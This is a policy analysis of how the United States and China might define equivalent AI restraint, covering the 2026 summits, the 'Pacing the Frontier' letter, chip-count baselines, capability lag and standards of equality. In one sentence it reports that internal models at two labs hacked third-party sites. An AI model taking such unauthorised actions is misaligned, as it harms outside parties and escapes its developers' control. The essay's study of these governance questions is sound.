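# Defining equivalent AI restraint between the United States and China

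## What a matching AI pledge is and where US–China talks stand

A reciprocal pledge is a commitment that one side keeps only if the other takes a step that both accept as equivalent. Suppose the United States and China each promise that no developer under their authority will train a stronger AI model for one year. The same promise would affect them quite differently, because one country starts with better models and about ten times as many of the specialised chips that training requires.

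The pledge's effect depends on what "stronger" means. If it means stronger than a country's own best model, the country that is behind must stay behind for the year. If it means stronger than the best model anywhere, the country behind may keep training until it catches up, while the other waits. Unequal chip supplies also make it hard to judge whether both sides give up the same amount. The side with more chips withdraws more hardware from training and can argue that it has given up more. But it keeps the hardware, can use it to run its existing models, and resumes training with a tenfold advantage when the year ends.

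The promise in this example is a pause, which halts the development of more capable models for a set time or until the parties meet some condition. A cap limits a measured quantity, such as the number of chips a country owns or the amount of calculation in one training run, and lets development continue beneath that limit. Chips matter to both pauses and caps because they supply most of the compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. The leader is the side with the more capable models, currently the United States, and the follower is the other side, currently China. A pledge that lasted for years would have to allow for the two to switch places.

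Four differences between the countries make a matching pledge hard to define. The United States has far more compute, and it restricts what China may buy. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese industry has had to build around its shortage of compute. American models are also more capable, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, has put the lead at only three to six months (Miami Herald, *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*).

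Chinese and American companies also distribute their models differently. Chinese developers release many of their best models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, while the leading American labs keep theirs closed. A ban on open-weight releases of strong models would therefore disrupt Chinese companies' strategy more than that of the American labs.

The remaining difference is in state control over AI labs. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, judges in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the Chinese Communist Party believes it has China's labs under control. The US government has relied on export controls and a nominally voluntary framework whose text it has kept secret, but it has still used its powers with some force. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos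 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone GPT-5.6's general release and first offer it with different levels of restricted access. These interventions restricted access to finished models, whereas a pause would have to restrict training itself.

### What the 2026 summits produced

The United States and China began official talks on AI before the current round. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a first government meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that nuclear weapons should always remain under human control. After Xi and President Donald Trump met in Busan in 2025, both governments said they would continue to cooperate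 on AI.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the government dialogue. While the delegations were still meeting, Bessent told CNBC that they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke more generally, saying on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit refers to a relationship built on "fairness and reciprocity", but the phrase describes relations as a whole rather than terms for AI.

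On 20 September, a few days before Xi came to Washington, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and suggested that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. They did not discuss chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The summit adopted Bessent's proposal, and both governments said in statements published on 26 September that they would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

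The White House calls the new forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The name is misleading to newcomers because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, not just for hypothetical systems that surpass human ability. The dialogue's stated subject is the "risks and benefits" of AI. A larger gap, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, is that the September terms do not make clear which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

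In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

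Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is an American official's oral summary, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) attributes the agreement to him throughout. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in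 Miami.

As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed on a forum, an alert channel and a principle about military decisions, but not on any limit to AI development. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as carrying no commitment to slow AI down. The military principle concerns the use of AI, so a government could honour it completely while its companies trained larger models every month. The alert channel may be more useful for a future pledge, because governments that already report accidents to each other have some practice in sharing information about their developers. But the two governments have not agreed on a threshold for an alert, so it is hard to say how much information they will share through the channel.

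### The call to "pace the frontier" and the American reply

Much of the demand for restraint has come from inside American AI companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Simon Willison listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the 1,324 people who had signed by then.

The signatories worried about automated AI development, in which AI models do a growing part of the research that produces their successors. If models eventually improve themselves without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, their abilities could grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control them. Society may then need to slow development to gain time. But every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world "lacks the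 technical and governance tools" to slow down together, according to the letter, as reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The employees therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

The letter asks for less than some of the coverage suggests. Its signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development later if necessary, but they did not define the mechanisms they had in mind. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* makes clear that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. Citing it as support for an immediate one-year pause goes beyond what its signatories asked for.

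OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic said that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. Both companies had recent reason for concern, having disclosed in July that internal models had hacked third-party sites. Both paused training on new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. The Center for American Progress observed that neither followed its endorsement with a formal pause. That is consistent with the letter's argument that a company would be at too great a disadvantage if it slowed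 down alone.

At a public event on 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." At an event hosted by the news site Breitbart, he added that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also records this remark.

Taken by itself, the first remark is an argument against the United States pausing alone. A reciprocal pledge is designed to answer that objection, because the American commitment would lapse if China did not keep its own. The Center for American Progress cautiously suggested that Chinese cooperation might change Bessent's calculation, but acknowledged that it might not.

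Bessent's other statements support the pessimistic reading. In May he called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead. In June he said that China was willing to discuss AI only "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", according to an article on the website of the Office of Senator Banks (2026). On this view, China is willing to negotiate only because of the American lead, and a pledge that allowed China to catch up would be a loss for the United States even if China kept every term. Verification can address the worry that China would cheat, but it would not satisfy an official who wants the gap to remain. Terms that satisfied him would have to preserve the American lead, and a Chinese negotiator would be likely to refuse them.

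In October, Bessent criticised AI "alarmism" but accepted that safe development and closer cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). So far, that cooperation has covered testing practices and incident alerts.

### What Chinese officials have said about slowing down

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow how fast they advance their models. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said they agreed. Two days later Guo Jiakun responded for the Chinese government, telling reporters that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI and served no one's interest. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented his remarks as a response to the chief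 executives' call for a slowdown.

Guo's reply is weak evidence about how China would receive an offer with equal terms. Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) reports that a Reuters journalist asked Guo about both the appeal to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Guo's complaint about people who spread "threat narratives" fits that claim at least as well as it fits the appeal. Amodei had also urged the US government to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), so officials in Beijing could easily see the essay as a proposal that American companies slow down while China remains short of chips.

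The next day, a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo to say more about the slowdown, and this time he neither endorsed nor rejected one. He said that the faster the technology advances, the more precisely governments must judge how much to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve their measures against loss of control. He said that China gives equal weight to development and security, and pointed to version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had published the day before with an updated classification of risks. He added that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution alone, and that China supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

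That last point is a kind of objection, most clearly to a slowdown that American companies organise among themselves. It could also apply to a pledge between two governments, although China has still been willing to open a bilateral dialogue. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao tries to reconcile the two positions by arguing that Chinese–American cooperation should not create a "G2" that governs for everyone else, but that no framework can be effective without both countries. In the same collection, Xiao Qian recommends incident channels, joint discussion of safety testing and confidence-building measures in military AI. These proposals are close to what the summits produced and do not include a limit on development.

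Xi has spoken more about controlling AI than about speed. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, he asked governments to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to a translation quoted by the Center for American Progress. The think tank sees a possible common interest, since an uncontrollable model from an American lab could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It also cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. China's state broadcaster has set out two conditions for talks.

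The plainest refusal came from Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. At a Hong Kong forum on 2 December, he answered the American calls for a slowdown by saying, "Development is paramount," according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Gao was speaking on a panel and not for the government, but his advisory post gives his opinion more weight than an ordinary academic's. He accepted regulation but wanted it to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. By that reasoning, a shared rule against particular dangerous capabilities would stand a better chance in Beijing than a pause on all stronger models.

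## Measuring each side's chips and models before setting terms

Before China and the United States could agree on a limit, they would have to agree on a baseline, meaning the quantities and the date from which each side's restraint counts. For AI, the baseline would cover at least the chips each country can use and the capability of its best models. Researchers' estimates of both vary widely. Estimates of the American advantage in chips range from 3:1 to 30:1, depending on what researchers count.

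### From a chip count to a common unit

A negotiator would start with the stock, meaning all the AI chips a country has acquired and can still use. No public register lists them, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates the stock from financial reports, company disclosures and similar evidence. The results are approximate even for American companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* puts the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 between 2 million and 3 million. Chinese figures are harder to establish. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the public data on Chinese systems as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

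Counting every chip equally hides most of the American advantage in computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. The Chinese total consisted of about 2.7 million chips modified for the Chinese market and 1.9 million made by Huawei. According to the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

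Analysts therefore convert chips to H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022. They divide a chip's processing speed by the H100's and multiply the result by the number of chips. If a chip runs at half the H100's speed, 10,000 of them count as 5,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate is based on satellite imagery, a model of the cooling equipment's power use, company disclosures and the efficiency of the Ascend chips that Huawei probably installed there.

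The conversion depends on what the chips are for. Processing speed matters a great deal in training, but a chip that runs finished models also needs fast memory and fast links to other chips. Epoch AI recently built a separate index for running models. Its *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times in a year, while ordinary compute grew 2.6 times. A country could look stronger or weaker depending on which measure the negotiators chose.

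Differences in software also make the two sides' chips harder to compare. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask to count Huawei chips at less than their specified performance, since they do less useful work than their specifications suggest. American negotiators could answer that software improves, and that an adjustment agreed in 2026 would understate China's stock by 2028.

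Harithas's paper also shows how badly a comparison can go wrong when the two figures measure different things. It compares the 8,840 exaflops it attributes to five American AI companies at the end of 2024 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second) with a Chinese target of 300 exaflops, a ratio of about thirty to one. But the Chinese figure is the goal of a single state programme to pool computing power, not an estimate of the country's chips, and Harithas himself suggests that Beijing may have chosen it to mislead.

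### Counting by owner, location or user

Suppose a Singaporean company rents all 10,000 H100 chips in its Malaysian data centre to a developer in Beijing. China has none of these chips if they are counted by owner or location, but all 10,000 if they are counted by user.

The most recent count by location comes from customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), a ratio of about seven to one.

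Ownership data give a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, before counting any other American owner. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data to put China's share at around 11%, but it measures chips by the electricity they draw, which probably overstates China's share. The Horinger site needs 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. If Horinger is typical of Chinese-made hardware, a megawatt in such a data centre provides roughly half as much compute as a megawatt at OpenAI. China's share of processing power would then be below 11%, and the American advantage would be closer to the often-quoted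 ten to one.

Counting compute by user raises China's total, because Chinese companies rent a lot of American hardware. King (2026) calculated in May, in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be increasing China's compute by more than 60%. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December, tries to include all the compute available to Chinese firms. It compares this total with the compute installed in the United States and finds an American advantage of six or seven to one for 2027 if controls stay loose. Because it counts the American side by location and the Chinese side by user, a chip in Virginia that a Chinese company rents could appear on both sides.

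Each side has a reason to oppose the counting method that favors the other. American officials would object to counting chips by owner, because a Chinese developer could train a frontier model on rented chips that the baseline did not attribute to China. Chinese officials could reply that rented chips are a weak asset because Washington can cut off access at any time, an argument that became much stronger in November.

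Counting chips by user is also harder when the user is not the model's developer. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. If an American company downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it in Texas for American customers, the chips help the Chinese developer's product reach the market but don't give that developer any capacity to train a successor. A baseline for restraint in training could therefore count these chips as American. It is less clear which side they should count toward under a limit on the use of AI.

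National totals are also a poor guide to who could train the next model. Epoch AI found that most AI compute lies outside the leading labs, and OpenAI split its own roughly evenly in 2025 between research and serving users. Harithas argues that the decisive question is whether China can gather enough chips for one lab to match the best American one. A useful baseline would therefore list the largest clusters separately. Horinger has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

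### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

Smuggling adds the most uncertainty to China's total. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute. That implies a total of about 2 million, including some 1.3 million that were imported legally or made in China. The total would be about 1.6 million with the low smuggling estimate and 2.9 million with the high one. For comparison, OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million in 2025.

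Epoch AI explains that the estimate covers only chips physically moved into China, so any rented capacity is additional. Epoch's ownership data exclude smuggled chips, so a negotiator who relied on the ownership figure alone would miss perhaps a third of China's stock.

Other analysts think the problem is larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At OpenAI's ratio of electricity to compute, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, in the upper part of Epoch's range. However, the newer figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

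Much of the public evidence comes from trade statistics that do not match. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap with Taiwan is even wider, with China reporting 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. Part of that gap is innocent, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it sent the server. A server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues infer from the average price, between $350,000 and $450,000 each, that many of them contain AI chips.

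Chinese-made chips currently change the totals much less. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

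One of the main estimates of the American advantage is based on a sample of computing clusters that covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster capacity. *US vs China*, an anonymous data page, reproduces Epoch's March 2025 figures for this sample: 850,000 H100-equivalents for the United States and 110,000 for China.

| What is counted | Date | US to China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, regardless of power | End of 2025, projected | 3 to 1 | CSIS |
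| H100-equivalents in a sample of clusters | March 2025 | 8 to 1 | *US vs China* |
| Compute by location, including Chinese-made chips | Since 2022 | 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Compute in the US against all compute available to Chinese firms | 2027, loose controls | 6 or 7 to 1 | Rhodium Group |
| The same, with strict enforcement | 2027 | 12 to 1 | Rhodium Group |

For a pledge negotiated now, seven to one is a better working figure than ten to one, though the ratio could move quickly in either direction.

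### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until late 2026, American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but generally let them rent the same chips abroad. On 19 November the US Commerce Department closed much of that route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that will provide "significant" compute to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rule also applies to Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials decide on applications case by case.

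The rule defines "significant" by a score called total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The threshold is 12 million for a single data centre. An Nvidia H200 scores below 21,000 under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, so a provider could rent out at least 570 of these chips before it needed a licence. That is small by current standards, less than 1% of Horinger's capacity.

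The rule adds up the chips in data centres that share resources and workloads over a network, to stop providers from dividing a large cluster among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Online shops and social media companies can keep renting chips for commercial recommender systems.

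The same rule requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. American-headquartered companies are exempt if they report what they ship. Four days after the rule took effect, Commerce also placed export restrictions on seven Southeast Asian entities, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

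Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has passed the House of Representatives, would give the government broader authority over cloud services. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), industry groups and foreign governments oppose such broad authority, and officials would still have to decide what counts as an export when no chip crosses a border. A baseline that counted chips by user would have the same problem of definition.

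The rule could have a large effect on Chinese developers. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually issues a major release every six months. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the company expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has already had to delay its GLM-5.5 model. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay to the new rule and to American labs' measures against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

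Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule does not impose, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has reason to describe the damage as severe. Still, the forecast suggests that Moonshot does much of its work on rented chips, so a baseline that ignored them would misstate what the company can do. Moonshot may also depend on restricted hardware of its own. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said in July that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

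### How fast the totals are changing

A baseline goes out of date quickly because the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Sales growth has slowed a little since the surge of 2023, and the compute in the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Even so, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, about as much compute as all of China had at the end of 2025.

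The United States also leads in investment. *US vs China* reproduces figures from Stanford University's AI Index that put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025 and Chinese private investment at $12.4 billion. These figures leave out state money, so the real gap is probably smaller. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they have less income to spend on chips even where they can get them.

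The forecasts diverge after 2027. If Washington takes a more transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies, Rhodium expects the American advantage to fall to five to one or three to one by 2030, depending on how well China's own chip production grows. If Washington enforces strict controls, Rhodium expects an advantage of between five to one and seventeen to one. CFR, a New York foreign-policy institute, estimates that if the United States licensed and exported three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

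China may also need more electricity per unit of compute. Epoch projects that Horinger will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028 while its power use more than doubles, from 170 to 351 megawatts. China could offset some of this inefficiency by building power stations faster than the United States does, but it cannot replace missing chips with electricity alone.

### Estimating the capability lag

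The capability lag is the number of months since the leader's models were as capable as the follower's are now. To estimate it, researchers combine the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) into a single scale. They then find the date when the best American score first reached today's best Chinese score. If the best Chinese model scores 150 in December and an American model first reached 150 in May, the lag is seven months.

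Researchers have also found a lead of roughly seven months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses this figure, taken from work that Luke Emberson of Epoch AI published earlier in the year. Bessent's estimate of three to six months is shorter, but it is a politician's remark with no published method. The Stanford index reports that on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points in early 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points across several measures in early 2023. Percentage points do not convert into months, however, and users may be unable to tell two strong models apart on everyday questions even if one is much better at long research tasks.

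All these estimates predate the November rule and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which surprised Silicon Valley in July. K3 may have shortened the lag, and the delays to later Chinese models may since have lengthened it.

The timing of releases alone can move the measured lag by months. If a developer releases a major model every six months, the lag grows steadily until the next release and then drops. A one-year interval would make the swings larger. Government action can also distort the dates. When the US government held back Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, it delayed outside testing without making the companies' best models any less capable. A negotiator would do better to average the lag over at least one full release cycle than to rely on a single day's leaderboard.

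Unreleased models are a more serious difficulty. Public benchmarks compare released models, but American labs keep stronger ones for internal use, such as those behind July's hacking incidents. If such a model is four months ahead of any public model, a measured lag of seven months is really eleven months, unless Chinese labs are also holding models back. They have less reason to do so, because they win users mainly by releasing open-weight models, but nobody outside these companies can be sure.

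Distillation makes the Chinese scores harder to interpret. Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, but researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said that evidence was lacking. To the extent that Chinese developers distill American models, their models' scores reflect American work, and the lag is a less reliable measure of how fast China could advance alone. The lag also differs from catch-up time, the months that China would need to reach the present American level if American developers stopped.

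### How each side could manipulate the baseline

Whether a government would want to overstate or understate its chip count depends on how the pledge will use the count. Both sides will want a high count if each may keep the chips it has on the counting date, but a low one if each must switch off a fifth of its declared chips, because undeclared chips can go on running. Negotiators could agree on the counting method before they discuss the pledge's formula, while neither side is sure which error would help it. Both would probably guess, but they would find it harder to tailor the method to the result.

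Announcing a future date would give both sides a reason to build as much as they can before it. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take twelve, so a year's notice would be enough to add very large clusters. At the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, a three-month delay would raise the world's total by about a third. The United States would gain more from the delay, because its companies can buy nearly all the chips they can afford, while Chinese companies depend on Huawei, licences and smugglers.

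Using a past date prevents this, but the parties must then agree on which one. Beijing would prefer a date before 19 November 2026, while its companies could still rent chips overseas without a special licence. Washington would prefer one after 17 February 2027, when the deadline for existing providers will have passed. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement against rental and smuggling, together with a halt to H200 exports, would move the 2027 ratio from 6:1 to 12:1. American officials could therefore halve China's relative position by choosing when to count, even if no Chinese developer had broken a promise. Averaging over four quarters would reduce the effect of any one date, but because stocks are growing so fast, the average would be about a third below the latest figure.

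Undeclared chips are the hardest problem, and smuggling has already brought many into China. Listing them would expose the companies that bought them to American penalties, so Beijing would be tempted to leave them out. American negotiators, who have their own estimates, would then immediately accuse it of cheating. The two governments could avoid this by declaring an amnesty and counting all chips in the baseline regardless of how they arrived, but Congress would probably see that as a reward for breaking American law.

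China could also conceal whole clusters. Harithas suggests that it might place them in aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near hydroelectric dams, where a data centre's electricity use would not stand out. The United States might then discover major advances only one or two years later, he suggests. Rented capacity can be even easier to miss in a count. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal compliance, but the same separation could keep each cluster below a pledge's threshold.

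Developers could use similar tactics to distort the model side of the baseline. A developer that expects a limit tied to its best model on the counting date could release an unfinished model early to raise its measured level. If the pledge demanded more restraint from the side that was ahead, an American lab could hold back its strongest model until after the count.

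## Choosing a standard of equality

With an agreed baseline, negotiators would know how much compute each country has, but not how much each should give up. They also need a standard of equality, which is a way to decide when two concessions match. The options are the same rule for both sides, equal absolute cuts, equal percentage cuts, a common ceiling, a fixed ratio, equal cost and equal security. Most of these would produce similar terms for two countries that started with equal compute. But the United States starts ahead of China, and its advantage could nearly double under one standard and disappear under another.

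In a 1986 article in the journal International Organization, the political scientist Robert Keohane treated reciprocity as an exchange of roughly equal value and distinguished two forms. In specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange items of equivalent value, as in a well-defined treaty. In diffuse reciprocity, the partners define equivalence less strictly, may deal with a group of countries, and depend on a shared sense of obligation. Keohane thought neither form offered a perfect formula for cooperation.

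An AI pledge between two rivals would have to be specific. In the notes to *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986), Keohane related specific reciprocity to economic exchange, in which the parties spell out the benefits precisely and need no trust. *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002) points out that such partners also make each concession highly conditional on the other. But no authority above the two governments can set the value of a concession, so each would judge for itself whether the other had given enough.

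World trade rules offer one way to treat unequal partners. Keohane mentions in his notes that developing countries receive exceptions to the usual demand for matching concessions, and that governments argue about when a fast-growing economy should "graduate" to full reciprocity. China could ask for a similar allowance in compute, and the United States would then want to know when it would end.

### One example under seven standards

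Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10. The real ratio is probably closer to seven to one, but ten to one keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Standard | Term in the example | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule | Neither side adds compute | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Equal absolute cuts | Each gives up 5 units | 95 | 5 | 19 to 1 |
| Equal percentage cuts | Each gives up 20% | 80 | 8 | 10 to 1 |
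| Common ceiling | Neither may exceed 50 | 50 | up to 50 | down to 1 to 1 |
| Fixed ratio | 5 to 3, with the leader at 50 | 50 | up to 30 | 5 to 3 |
| Equal cost | Each gives up $20 billion a year | 80 | 5 | 16 to 1 |
| Equal security | Each has time to answer a secret advance | no fixed number | no fixed number | no fixed ratio |

Equal absolute cuts heavily favour the leader. If the leader has 100 units and the follower has 10, a cut of five units each removes a twentieth of the leader's stock and half of the follower's, and a cut of ten units each leaves the follower with nothing. China would have no reason to accept this standard for compute.

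Equal percentage cuts preserve the ratio between the two countries' compute. If the leader has 100 units, the follower has 10, and both cut 20 percent, the leader can say that it gave up ten times as much hardware, 20 units against 2, and that the absolute gap shrank from 90 units to 72. The follower can reply that some tasks require a minimum amount of compute. If training a frontier model takes 9 units, the follower can train one before the cut and none after it, while the leader can still train eight at once.

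A common ceiling favours the follower, but how much depends on where it is set. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10. A ceiling of 100 stops the leader from growing and lets the follower grow tenfold. A ceiling of 50 halves the leader's compute and lets the follower grow fivefold. A ceiling of 10 makes the leader give up 90% of its stock, while the follower gives up nothing. However, while American export controls keep China short of chips, a high ceiling would allow growth that China could not achieve for years, so Chinese negotiators would probably ask for access to chips as well.

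The equal-cost line assumes that a unit of compute earns the leader $1 billion a year and the follower $4 billion, because the follower has few units and uses them only for its most valuable work. At equal cost, the follower gives up a quarter as many units as the leader but still falls further behind.

### Freezing what each side has

The simplest way to apply the same rule to both sides is a freeze. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on one in May 1972, in the Interim Agreement that concluded SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. From 1 July, neither side could start building fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles. According to the official commentary in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), the United States had 1,054 of these launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,618, including those under construction. The United States could have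 up to 710 missile launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950, but each could reach its limit only by scrapping older launchers. Before any such replacement, the combined total on land and at sea was 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, which gave the Soviet Union 38% more.

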